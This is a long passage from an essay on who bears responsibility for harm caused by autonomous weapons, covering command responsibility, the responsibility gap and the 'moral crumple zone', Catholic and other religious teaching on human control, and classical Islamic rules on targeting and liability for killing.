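The general who approved these munitions for the whole front never chose a particular flight, but he accepted the combined risk of all of them. A commander whose flight encounters one ambulance at dusk takes a 2% risk of hitting it. If 200 flights each encounter one, the chance of hitting at least one ambulance is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If the general had read the test report, a prosecutor could argue that he knew civilians would die, though it is unclear whether a court would accept this kind of statistical knowledge.

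The engineer knew about the weapon's flaw, but the commander, who didn't, decided when to launch. Coco calls this "the problem of many hands". The tracing condition is meant to prevent this by requiring that somebody understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

### Command responsibility without a subordinate

A commander can be guilty of crimes she did not order. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists what a court must find under the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court: that the commander had a subordinate, that she knew or should have known about the subordinate's crimes, and that she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

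The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons well. Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a weapon is different from controlling a person. Unlike a weapon, a soldier can understand an order, refuse it and fear punishment.

The commander may also have no crime to answer for. Rethinking SLIC, a site on liability for international crimes, notes that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, which a robot without a guilty mind may be unable to commit. Coco finds the same obstacle to convicting people of aiding and abetting a fully autonomous system.

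A commander's liability also depends on what they knew or should have known. Malik and colleagues recount that in the *Blaškić* case, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and required that the superior actually had information that put them on notice of offences. The Rome Statute is broader and also covers military commanders who "should have known". But a munition that misidentifies a vehicle and dives within seconds may give no warning that anyone could have noticed.

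In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Developers, procurement officers and operators could then count as commanders. They also propose treating AI as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly rely on it in ways that make unlawful results more likely would be guilty as accessories. Their main example is Israel's use of decision-support software in Gaza, where a person nominally approved each target.

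This would reach the official who left out the warning, who is usually overlooked when attention is on the battlefield. But it requires courts to pretend that software commits crimes, and it treats an engineer as a commander even though the engineer has no authority over how the army fights. Coco's simpler approach treats the weapon as an instrument, so a person who uses it with the necessary guilty mind has committed the crime directly. If that person is a soldier and the general lets it happen, ordinary command responsibility still applies to the general.

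The two approaches may agree about the second ambulance. The first strike puts the commander on notice. If she launches again at dusk without finding out what went wrong, a court that accepts recklessness could convict her directly. She can also fulfil the practical equivalent of her duty to prevent and punish by grounding the munitions and reporting the fault. The law is much stronger on repeated failures than on the first, provided someone investigates the first and tells the people still using the weapon.

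### Answering for a risk

Many critics reply to Sparrow that whoever releases an unpredictable weapon answers for the risk. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander had control, because she could have left the weapon switched off, and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make errors. This is a good reason to demand an explanation from her but a weaker reason to blame her, because any weapon may fail and armies could not fight if taking any such risk were wrong. Blame also depends on whether this particular risk was reasonable.

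Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed in central Africa, along with the other adults who gave the children weapons. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to anyone or anything unfit for it, including a child or a nearly autonomous robot.

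Simpson and Müller do find a smaller gap in responsibility, which they illustrate with the example of a bridge. The engineer must build it to a required standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If a once-in-300-years flood then destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere. A weapon might likewise meet its required standard and still attack one civilian for every 100 fighters. If everyone had done their job, no one would be to blame for that civilian's death. They accept this only if the weapon puts enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk is as low as technology allows.

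Sparrow thinks a weapon that regularly causes such deaths is unacceptable. But soldiers also kill people through reasonable mistakes, and armies do not stop using soldiers for that reason. In the earlier example of the village, a human unit wrongly killed ten civilians and a machine six. Suppose some of the unit's killings were crimes and nobody was to blame for the machine's. A rule that someone must always be answerable would then favour sending the unit so that someone could be put on trial, and the four additional deaths are a strong objection to that rule.

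Unlike the flood, the ambulance case involved a flaw that the army knew about and could have dealt with cheaply. The strike on the school in Minab is closer to the ambulance case, since an analyst had flagged the changes to the site years earlier. An army is making an excuse when it calls deaths like these unavoidable.

Miller suggests that armies close gaps in responsibility by redesigning jobs. If one officer had a formal duty to pass on test results, omitting the sentence from the manual would breach that duty. Miller also holds that people who act together can be jointly responsible, so each answers for the result along with the others, and that commanders usually deserve heavier punishment than their subordinates. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also locates responsibility in the chain of command.

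Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The person's consent partly answers Sparrow's objection about unfairness. The arrangement might also prevent deaths if the volunteer insisted on better tests before signing. But the person named to the victim's family may have had nothing to do with the mistake.

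### When the nearest person takes the blame

Reformers who worry that nobody will answer for a death can cause the wrong person to be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. The human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

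In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on an indirect reading, which was wrong. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

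In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while it drove itself.

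These people made mistakes, or may have, but Elish argues that attention to those mistakes hid the decisions of designers and managers. Operators are not always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing it before the story became public. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not court judgments, so these cases do not show how a military court would decide.

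The munition's operator is in a worse position than the pilots, who had several minutes to act. The system's log records his name, the alert and no button press. The evidence against the official is that a sentence is missing from a manual. An inquiry under pressure to name a culprit quickly will probably name the operator before the official.

Some legal remedies would increase this danger. Coco discusses strict liability, which would allow a conviction without proof of intent or recklessness. The scholar Christine Carpenter has suggested it for "ultrahazardous" AI attacks. If it applied to whoever launched the munition, the commander would be convicted even though the army had withheld the warning from her. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability too. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that armies mostly use AI in teams of people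 and machines, and that the rules must be rethought to avoid accountability gaps and misplaced responsibility.

### Control that prevents and control that only assigns blame

Human control closes the responsibility gap when the same person has both the knowledge and the power to prevent a wrongful attack. If the manual had included a warning about poor light, the commander could have waited until morning. If she had launched anyway, she would clearly have been responsible. A rule that grounds the munitions after any unexplained strike on civilians would also close the gap for later attacks. Neither the warning nor the rule would require anyone to watch the munition in flight.

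For a supervisor's veto to work in this way, Miller requires enough time and information for a reasonably reliable moral judgement about whether to override the weapon. With 30 seconds and a clear picture, the operator could have recognised the ambulance and saved three people. Coco notes that someone who has a duty to stop a system, realises that it is acting unlawfully and deliberately does nothing may be guilty by omission. But the button gave the operator no real power when he had six seconds and a blurred picture, and mainly ensured that his name would be in the log. Miller holds that when an engagement is too fast for the supervisor to make that judgement, the commanders who decided to use the weapon are responsible.

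The same test applies to officers who sign approvals. An officer who approves a target labelled "truck" without seeing the original image has accepted blame for a decision he could not check. A senior officer who gives open-ended approval to use a weapon has control only if she can also demand test results and withdraw the weapon.

No form of control guards against an error that testing did not reveal and nobody had reason to suspect. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states, not individuals, would answer for the harm autonomous weapons cause. The nurse's family could then receive compensation even if there is nobody to convict.

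## Christian and other religious grounds for human control

The Catholic Church holds that killing is a moral act for which only a person can answer. In its view, the lack of a human decision to attack the nurse's ambulance would itself be a wrong, even if a state compensated her family. The Church argues this in Geneva through the Holy See, its central government, which takes part in the talks as a state does. Archbishop Tomasi (2013), in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, raised the subject with the treaty's members seven months after the campaign for a ban began.

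Secular philosophers reach similar conclusions from dignity or respect. The Catholic argument starts further back, with an account of what human intelligence is.

### Choosing and deciding

Pope Francis distinguished between choosing and deciding in his June 2024 address to the G7 leaders, published in full by the Holy See Press Office as *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He said a machine can choose one of several options by fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can also decide, which he described as more strategic and as something that "demands a practical evaluation". He linked deciding to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation when no rule settles it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who shaped much of Catholic ethics, called this virtue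 prudence and held that military command needs its own form of it.

Suppose a munition detects two army trucks, one of them parked beside a farmhouse with a family inside. Software can choose the truck in the open, and a programmer can set in advance how much risk to civilians is acceptable. But practical wisdom concerns particular cases, and the programmer sets that limit without knowing about this family.

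Francis took his own example from the courts, where some judges use software to help decide whether a prisoner can serve his sentence at home. The software predicts whether he will reoffend from categories such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating, so even an unpaid parking fine from years ago could count against him. But Francis said that people keep developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take that into account. On a battlefield, a fighter might be about to surprise us by surrendering.

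The point of the example is that a person can treat someone else as free to change, whatever the record suggests. It does not show that people predict better, since human judges and soldiers cannot foresee such surprises either. Francis concluded that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being". He had just said that machines do choose, so he was ruling out letting software select the person to be killed, as well as letting it make the final decision.

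### Recognising another person

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of its departments, gives the theological reasoning behind this position. It says that human dignity comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on ability. A soldier too badly wounded to do anything therefore keeps full dignity, and a machine does not gain dignity by becoming more capable. The note also says that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, a history and relationships, whereas engineers call a machine intelligent because of the results it produces. In the note's account, only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences.

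According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), the Holy See's position paper for the November 2026 conference in Geneva holds that machines can only calculate, while moral judgement also involves "recognizing others as people". On this view, a machine may correctly classify a man as an enemy soldier without recognising him as a person.

The Church's documents differ on whether the inability to replicate moral discernment is a limit of today's technology or of any technology. The Vatican note says in one place that AI cannot "currently" replicate it, which leaves open that it might one day. The Holy See's ambassador in Geneva went further in 2021, saying that this capacity "cannot be replaced by, or programmed into, a machine", as Catholic News Agency reports. Only the ambassador's objection would still apply to a weapon that passed every test, but it depends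 on a belief about human nature that many governments don't share.

For someone who does share it, a machine's better test score does not settle the question. Francis told the G7 that an ethical decision must consider values and duties as well as outcomes. But neither his address nor the note discusses a machine that would wrongly kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. A Catholic who accepts the argument has to face the case of the village, where four more people die if humans keep the decision, and will find little guidance in the documents.

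The religious arguments do help with the case of the thoughtless conscript. The note treats reason as part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", so a frightened soldier remains a moral agent, which a machine never is. This resembles the secular argument that the capacity for moral reasons is what matters, but Catholic teaching also demands that people use that capacity. The Second Vatican Council, the meeting of the world's bishops that ended in 1965, taught that blind obedience does not excuse someone who carries out a criminal order, and praised those who refuse. A weapon cannot refuse for reasons of conscience. The Holy See Mission to the United Nations has accordingly asked for rules under which lethal autonomous weapons "are controlled solely by humans", guided by individual conscience.

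### What this adds to just war theory

Just war theory began as a Christian attempt to say when believers may fight. Augustine wrote about the question in the early fifth century, and Aquinas later required that a war have a legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention. Other writers added that war must be a last resort and that its harm must be proportionate to the good it achieves. They also developed limits on how soldiers may fight, which influenced the modern rules on distinction and proportionality.

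The Vatican note objects to autonomous weapons under the just war condition that war be a last resort. It argues that they make war easier to wage, so a government may stop negotiating sooner. Secular critics count this as a drawback that the weapons' benefits might outweigh. In just war theory it is more serious, because a war that was not the last resort is unjust however carefully the army fights it. The note's prediction about governments is plausible, but it offers no data to support it.

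In the November paper, the Holy See also holds that applying distinction and proportionality takes human virtues that no machine can exercise, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* says these weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects" capable of complying with humanitarian law. That is true if complying means following a rule because one understands it, but it leaves open whether a person must apply the law to each target or can do so at launch.

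Another argument concerns what killing does to those who order it. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, who is training to be a Jesuit priest, objects in the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) that whoever authorises such a weapon "is never made to look the killing in the eye". He thinks talk of thresholds and acceptable risk can hide what people are really deciding. The Vatican note quotes Francis's related worry that remote control has made it harder to feel the devastation of war and the burden of responsibility for it.

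This objection, like the one about mercy, also applies to artillery, and Francis's remark was about weapons that people operate from a distance. Yet a drone pilot may watch a man for days before killing him, and suffer for it afterwards. Many armies would regard sparing the pilot that experience as a benefit of automation. On the Catholic view, the burden is useful because it gives the person who feels it a reason to hold back. The November paper adds that making peace afterwards depends partly on how the two sides fought, as Catholic World Report notes.

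Pope Leo XIV has complicated the argument's relation to just war theory. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI that he signed in May 2026, he called the theory outdated, according to an interview in Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026). He wrote that humanity has better tools for resolving conflicts, such as "dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness". Crux's *Leo in new AI text condemns culture of power that fuels war* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, was among those who had repeatedly invoked the theory to defend the war with Iran.

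If just war theory is outdated, it might seem odd to insist that soldiers apply its rules with prudence. The Holy See's diplomats avoid this problem in their November paper, which InfoVaticana observes stays within humanitarian law and does not dispute that armed defence can be legitimate. The demand for human control can be defended even if the theory is outdated, because someone who thinks that almost no war is just can still want a person to answer for each death in the wars that happen. But on that view, a strike may be wrong even if a human supervises it carefully.

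### The control the Holy See asks for

According to the November paper, lethal decisions must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Leo had used nearly the same words in a speech on 30 October, when he asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

"Self-aware" is an unusual requirement, since neither Article 36 nor the Delft philosophers ask for it. It seems to mean the person must realise she is deciding about someone's life. By this standard, an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a name on a list belongs to a man has not exercised control, even if the list is accurate. The November paper criticises AI in war for "reducing victims to data". This part of Catholic teaching therefore applies to decision-support software as well as autonomous weapons. Leo's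 message for the World Day of Peace 2027 also warns against handing military decisions to AI, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an*.

The Vatican note calls for accountability at each stage of a decision made with AI, and says that people who follow a system's results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it. Leo opposes giving AI systems legal personhood, partly because anyone they harmed would have to confront "a faceless entity". This rules out closing the responsibility gap by holding the machine responsible.

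The Holy See wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a moratorium while states negotiate it. It asked for a moratorium at a UN debate in 2025, according to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that it asked again in February 2026, weeks after the US defence secretary told his forces to build more AI and autonomy into their planning.

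The treaty would ban weapons that select people as targets or that could cause accidental casualties, and regulate the rest. By the second category, the Holy See probably means weapons whose users cannot keep such accidents within limits, since a literal reading would ban almost every weapon, including shells and guided missiles that can kill a passer-by. In 2021 it singled out swarms of small drones in cities, which might attack civilians in error, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2021). On this narrower reading, its position is close to the Red Cross's. The treaty would ban the munition that searches for radar trucks beside a town, but might only regulate one that searches for an uncrewed radar far out at sea.

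The Holy See has also tried to give moral concern some legal weight. After an April 2024 conference on these weapons in Vienna, it described growing public awareness as a "conscience publique" that states cannot ignore. The French phrase recalls the Martens clause, a provision in the treaties on war that protects people under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself.

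### Christians who accept such weapons

Not all Catholics reach the Pope's conclusion. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) says his faith and his profession are on opposite sides of the question, and argues for using military AI responsibly.

The public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention organised *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* (2019), signed by American evangelicals. Its article on war starts from love of neighbour and just war principles. It accepts that AI may save lives and protect civilians better, but requires people to oversee or review any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. It holds people fully morally responsible for such action and denies that anyone can delegate moral guilt to a machine.

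They share the Catholic premise about responsibility but allow much more. In their view, a person can bear full responsibility for a weapon without having chosen its target, and "review" might even take place after the strike. They differ because of how they treat the duty to protect. If loving one's neighbour includes shielding him from attack, there is an initial reason to favour a weapon that does this with fewer mistakes.

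Quakers and other pacifist Christians refuse to kill in war at all, so having a person decide to fire does not make an attack acceptable to them.

### Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu texts

Some older religious texts deal with problems similar to those raised by machines that select targets, though they were written without such machines in mind. Applying these texts to autonomous weapons is an inference, and scholars within each tradition could dispute it.

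The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law, holds that someone who sends an agent to do wrong does not generally bear the agent's guilt, because the agent should have refused. The rabbis consider whether this rule applies to a courtyard that takes possession of stolen goods on its owner's behalf. Ravina limits the rule to agents who have obligations of their own, and Rav Sama to agents who can choose whether to act. A courtyard has no obligations and cannot choose, so its owner is liable. A munition has no obligations either, so under Ravina's test whoever sent it is liable. Under Rav Sama's test, the sender's liability would depend on whether picking a target counts as a choice. The passage is about theft, and the Talmud discusses killing through an agent separately.

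Jewish law also imposes a strong duty to save life. A bystander may kill a pursuer to save the intended victim, but not if wounding the pursuer would be enough. This rule could favour a machine that stopped attackers with less force than a soldier would need, though jurists disagree about how far it extends to war.

Buddhist texts put more weight on intention. The monastic code in the Pali canon, an early collection of Buddhist scriptures, covers the case of a monk who digs a pit intending to kill whoever falls in. If a human being dies there, the monk has committed one of the gravest offences and loses his place in the order, even though he had no particular victim in mind. The rule applies only to monks, but the monk's position is much like that of a commander who releases a munition to find its own target.

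In another text from the canon, the Buddha tells a professional soldier that a warrior who dies in battle wishing his enemies dead will be reborn in hell. Here the harm to the killer comes from his state of mind. Owuamanam wants the person who authorises a killing to face it. A Buddhist might worry that bringing more people close to each killing only leads more people to wish to kill. They might therefore prefer fewer attacks to closer supervision.

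In the Hindu epic *Mahabharata*, the warriors Arjuna and Ashwatthama release weapons powerful enough to destroy the world, and two sages beg them to stop. Arjuna withdraws his, but Ashwatthama lacks the self-discipline to do the same and turns his against the unborn children of his enemies, for which Krishna curses him. In the story, the ability to recall a weapon is a test of who is fit to use it. This standard is stricter than the Red Cross's, which accepts weapons that nobody can recall if they disable themselves.

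### Statements across religions

In 2014 the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Catholic movement Pax Christi gathered religious leaders' signatures for an interfaith declaration against fully autonomous weapons. The signatories, including the Anglican archbishop Desmond Tutu, called robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and the sacredness of life, and asked governments to ban the weapons.

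The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which began at the Vatican in 2020, has wider support but is less specific. Francis presented it to the G7 as a set of principles that different cultures and religions could share even if they ranked values differently. Leaders from many religions, including Buddhists and Hindus, gathered in Hiroshima in July 2024 to support it, and Francis used the occasion to repeat his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The principles, such as transparency, responsibility and reliability, concern AI in general, so a religious leader who signs them does not necessarily agree with Francis about weapons.

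## Classical Islamic rules on targets, weapons and liability

By the end of the eighth century, Muslim jurists had worked out detailed rules on whom soldiers may attack, which weapons they may use when bystanders are near, and who must pay for a wrongful death. Muslim scholars who write about autonomous weapons today start from these rules. The early jurists disagreed, so these scholars often have several rules to choose from.

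### How jurists reach a ruling

Jurists distinguish *sharia*, God's law, from *fiqh*, the human effort to understand it. *Restraint in the Classical Islamic Law* (Mutaqin, 2023) describes sharia as absolute and fiqh as fallible. Most of the detailed rules on war are fiqh, so jurists could dispute them without doubting God's law. Four Sunni schools of law survive (the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), along with three Shia ones.

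A jurist looks first to the Qur'an, which Muslims regard as the word of God, and to the example of the Prophet Muhammad, known through reports called hadith. The consensus of jurists is also an authority. If none of these covers a case, the jurist can draw an analogy. For example, the Prophet forbade his soldiers to kill the hired men who looked after an enemy army's baggage and animals. *Islamic law and international humanitarian law* (Al-Dawoody, 2017) extends the ban to medics and military reporters, because they also serve an army without fighting. Textbooks usually list analogy as a fourth source of law, but *International law in general in the medieval Islamic world* (Fadel, 2022) calls it a technique of inference. Shia jurists rely on reason instead of analogy.

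Jurists call fresh reasoning from the sources to a new ruling *ijtihad*. They may also take account of custom, necessity and the public interest.

*Siyar* is the branch of Islamic law that deals with war, peace and relations between communities. Its leading early author was Muhammad al-Shaybani, who died in 805. He studied under Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, and for a time headed the judiciary of the Abbasid caliphate. The longer of his two books on siyar survives in a commentary by al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century jurist. Much of the early law consists of answers to questions. According to Fadel, these questions probably reflect the problems of soldiers and officials on the frontier with the Byzantine Empire.

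No state codified these rulings, and no enemy agreed to them. Al-Dawoody notes that some jurists gave priority to humanity and others to winning, so their rulings contradict each other. Because a later writer can find a classical authority for many different positions, it is important to know how many jurists shared a view.

### Whom soldiers may attack

Qur'an 2:190 commands believers to fight "those who fight against you" and not to transgress. Al-Razi, a commentator who died in 1209, took this to mean that a man who is willing or ready to fight is not a combatant until he joins the fighting. But Mutaqin finds that in Islamic tradition, every able-bodied adult man on the enemy side generally counted as a combatant. A soldier asleep in his barracks, whom modern law allows an army to kill, would be a combatant under this general view but not under al-Razi's.

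According to reports, the Prophet forbade killing women, children, old people, hired men and monks. His successor Abu Bakr gave a similar list to an army commander, and the next caliph, Umar, told his soldiers to spare farmers who did not fight.

Jurists disagreed about how far this protection extends because they disagreed about what justifies fighting an enemy. According to *Al-Sarakhsī's Contribution to the Islamic Law of War* (Al-Dawoody, 2015), most Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali jurists thought the enemy's aggression justified fighting, and they also protected disabled people, craftsmen and traders. A minority, including al-Shafi'i, thought unbelief justified fighting enemies who refused both to convert and to pay a tax to the Muslim state, and so protected far fewer people.

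Jurists' rulings on monks depended on the reasons they gave for killing or sparing people in war. SeekersGuidance's *Are Monks Considered a Valid Target In Jihad?* explains that the preferred Shafi'i ruling lets soldiers kill monks who pose no direct threat, because Qur'an 9:29 commands fighting unbelievers and makes no exception for monks, though the school also contains another view. Malikis spared monks who did not fight. *On Jihad*, a chapter of a Maliki manual with commentary, explains that this was because the monks' own people leave them alone, which puts them in the same position as women, and not out of respect for their religion. Landau-Tasseron (2006) argues that the Western term "non-combatants" does not suit Muslim law, and these disagreements support that argument.

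Anyone on the protected list can lose protection by fighting. In one report, the Prophet came across a woman's body after the battle of Hunayn in 630 and asked who had killed her. A soldier said she had tried to seize his sword to kill him. Later jurists took the story as permission to kill a woman who attacks. Malikis, however, hold that a woman who shouts a warning, stands guard or throws a stone keeps her protection, unless the stone kills someone. Mutaqin adds that a soldier who could not tell whether a figure was a man or a woman had to assume it was a woman and hold back.

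Capture restored protection, at least according to the Hanafis and al-Shafi'i. The Hanafis reasoned that killing a woman during battle stops the harm she is doing, but killing her afterwards is a punishment, and the law did not allow that punishment for women.

An enemy fighter could also save himself by asking for a promise of safety, called *aman*. Any Muslim, however low in rank, could grant it, and Fadel explains that it bound all other Muslims, at least provisionally. Al-Shaybani's longer book seldom sets punishments for individuals who break the rules of war, but it does for one breach of *aman*. *Exploring foundational convergence* (2021), which compares the book with modern law, cites a passage about a non-Muslim subject of the Muslim state who kills an enemy who holds *aman* and takes his property. The killer must pay compensation and also faces whipping and prison.

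### Weapons that endanger bystanders

Jurists agreed that an army could use mangonels, catapults that throw heavy stones, against a fortress if military necessity required it. The crew could aim at the fortress but, unlike a swordsman, could not see whom the stones would hit. Jurists disagreed about fire. Some prohibited it, others disliked it, and others allowed it out of necessity or in reply to an enemy who had used it. Al-Sarakhsi permitted burning and flooding fortifications.

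Night attacks raised the same problem, because soldiers who could not see the enemy had to rely on stones or fire. According to one report, the Prophet avoided attacking at night. According to another, when asked about night attacks that might kill women and children, he did not forbid them. Some jurists therefore disapproved of such attacks, while others permitted them and excused the deaths of women and children as incidental.

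When an enemy used human shields, most jurists allowed an attack out of military necessity, provided the soldiers aimed at the fighters and avoided the shields as far as they could. Al-Dawoody remarks that this seems impossible in practice. The soldiers' aim still mattered legally because it distinguished deaths they intended from deaths they only foresaw.

Jurists also disagreed about what counts as necessity. For al-Mawardi and al-Shirazi, it was the risk that the Muslim army would lose. Al-Qurtubi required that the whole Muslim nation would otherwise fall into enemy hands. When an enemy used Muslim captives as shields, al-Ghazali (d. 1111) allowed an attack only if it was necessary, was certain to work, and would save the entire community. He said passengers in a sinking boat may not throw one person overboard to save the rest, because the passengers are not the entire community. A minority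 of jurists prohibited attacks on Muslim shields altogether, citing Qur'an 48:25, in which God holds back punishment from Mecca because believers lived among its people.

The rules were stricter when Muslims fought Muslims. Khaled Abou El Fadl's *The Rules of Killing at War* (1999) finds that in such wars jurists allowed mangonels, fire and flooding only when absolutely necessary. These weapons were just as indiscriminate in wars against non-Muslims, so the difference must come from whom they might kill.

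Some armed groups now cite the rulings on night attacks and human shields to justify killing civilians, and some people draw an analogy from mangonels to chemical weapons. Al-Dawoody replies that jurists gave these rulings for wars with far less destructive weapons and that scholars need to reconsider them. This is convincing, because a jurist who accepted the risk from a mangonel's stones had not considered a weapon that could kill everyone in a town.

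### Capacity, intention and the kinds of killing

Jurists ask whether a person has legal capacity, or *ahliyya*, before they hold him liable. An adult of sound mind is a *mukallaf*, someone with full capacity to bear religious and legal obligations. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet said that God does not record the deeds of a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up, or an insane person until he recovers his reason. A child can still owe money. If he breaks a neighbour's jar, the neighbour can claim its value from the child's property, but nobody may punish the child. Fadel describes the underlying ability to take on obligations, called *dhimma*, as distinctively human, so an animal cannot owe anything.

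Among people with capacity, the consequences of a killing depend largely on intention. Meshaal (2024), in *Robot Crime And Its Provisions In Islamic Jurisprudence*, lists deliberate, quasi-deliberate and mistaken killing, and killing akin to a mistake. Hanafi jurists add killing by indirect cause. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

| Kind of killing | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
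| Deliberate | A man stabs his enemy with a sword | The family may demand his death, settle for payment or pardon him |
| Quasi-deliberate | He hits someone with a light stick, and the victim dies | Higher blood money and expiation |
| Mistaken | He shoots at a deer and hits a person | Blood money and expiation |
| Akin to a mistake | He rolls over in his sleep and crushes a child | Blood money and expiation |
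| Indirect cause | He digs a pit in a public road, and a traveller falls in | Blood money |

Other schools differ. Malikis, for example, generally recognise only deliberate and mistaken killing, because the Qur'an mentions no others.

Under Qur'an 4:92, someone who kills a believer by mistake must free a slave and pay blood money (*diya*) to the victim's family, unless they waive it. Anyone who has no slave to free must fast for two months in a row. The traditional payment for a free man was 100 camels, and most jurists set half of that for a woman. The killer's male relatives usually paid it for him, so the victim's family received compensation even if he was poor. He had to free a slave or fast himself, because this expiation was a duty to God. Alannah Travers, a legal researcher, calls this combination of legal and spiritual duties "dual accountability".

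Fadel explains that the verse requires blood money only if the victim belonged to the Muslim community or to a people at peace with it. If the victim came from a people at war with the Muslims, the killer owes only the expiation.

### The direct doer and the indirect cause

The Mecelle, an Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, sums up the Hanafi rules on causation. Someone who does harm directly is liable even if he did not mean to, while someone who causes harm indirectly is liable only if he did something wrongful. When both are involved, the direct doer is liable.

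A man who digs a well in a public road without permission is liable if a traveller falls in, because he had no right to dig there. If a second man pushes the traveller in, the second man is liable. If the well is on the digger's own land and a trespasser falls in, the digger owes nothing.

Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1223, applied similar reasoning to a mangonel. If three men shoot it and the stone kills someone by mistake, the relatives of each man owe a third of the blood money, but each man owes a full expiation. The men who pull the ropes and release the stone are liable, while a man who only loads the stone is not, just as someone who hands an archer an arrow is not liable for the shot.

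If a man tells a small child to kill somebody, many jurists outside the Hanafi school treat the man as the killer and the child as his instrument. The rule about direct doers therefore assumes that they understand what they are doing.

Jurists disagreed more about animals. Abu Hanifa held that a man who opens another person's birdcage owes the owner nothing if the bird flies away, because the bird chose to leave. His student al-Shaybani held the man liable, because birds naturally fly away. Al-Shafi'i held him liable only if the bird left at once.

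### Animals and trained hunters

According to a hadith, nobody owes compensation for harm done by a dumb beast. Jurists limited this to animals that nobody is controlling or has a duty to restrain. In Hanafi law, a rider on a public road is liable if his horse tramples or bites someone, but not if it kicks someone with its hind legs as it moves along, because he cannot prevent that. A dog's owner is liable for its bites if neighbours have warned him and he has not tied it up.

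In another report, a camel damaged a garden, and the Prophet ruled that gardeners must guard their land by day and herders must restrain their animals at night. Malik, al-Shafi'i and Ibn Hanbal therefore held herders liable for damage their animals did at night. Abu Hanifa did not hold them liable for damage by an animal that strayed by itself.

Under the *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century Hanafi manual, a man who sends an animal forward is liable if it strikes something straight away. If the animal turns aside when it could have kept going, his sending it no longer makes him liable for what it does next.

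Qur'an 5:4 allows Muslims to eat what trained hunting animals catch for them, and tells them to mention God's name over it. The hunter normally has to slaughter an animal himself for its meat to be lawful. If his dog kills the game, his act of sending the dog takes the place of slaughter, so jurists attached the main conditions to that moment. The hunter must be someone whose slaughter is valid, such as a Muslim, and he must say God's name and send the dog deliberately. If the dog runs off by itself and kills a hare, he may not eat the hare.

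The dog must also be trained to go when sent and stop when called, and most jurists required that it not eat the catch. The Prophet told the hunter Adi ibn Hatim not to eat game that his dog had started eating, because the dog might have caught it for itself. He also told Adi to leave the game if he found another dog beside his own, because Adi had said God's name only over his own dog.

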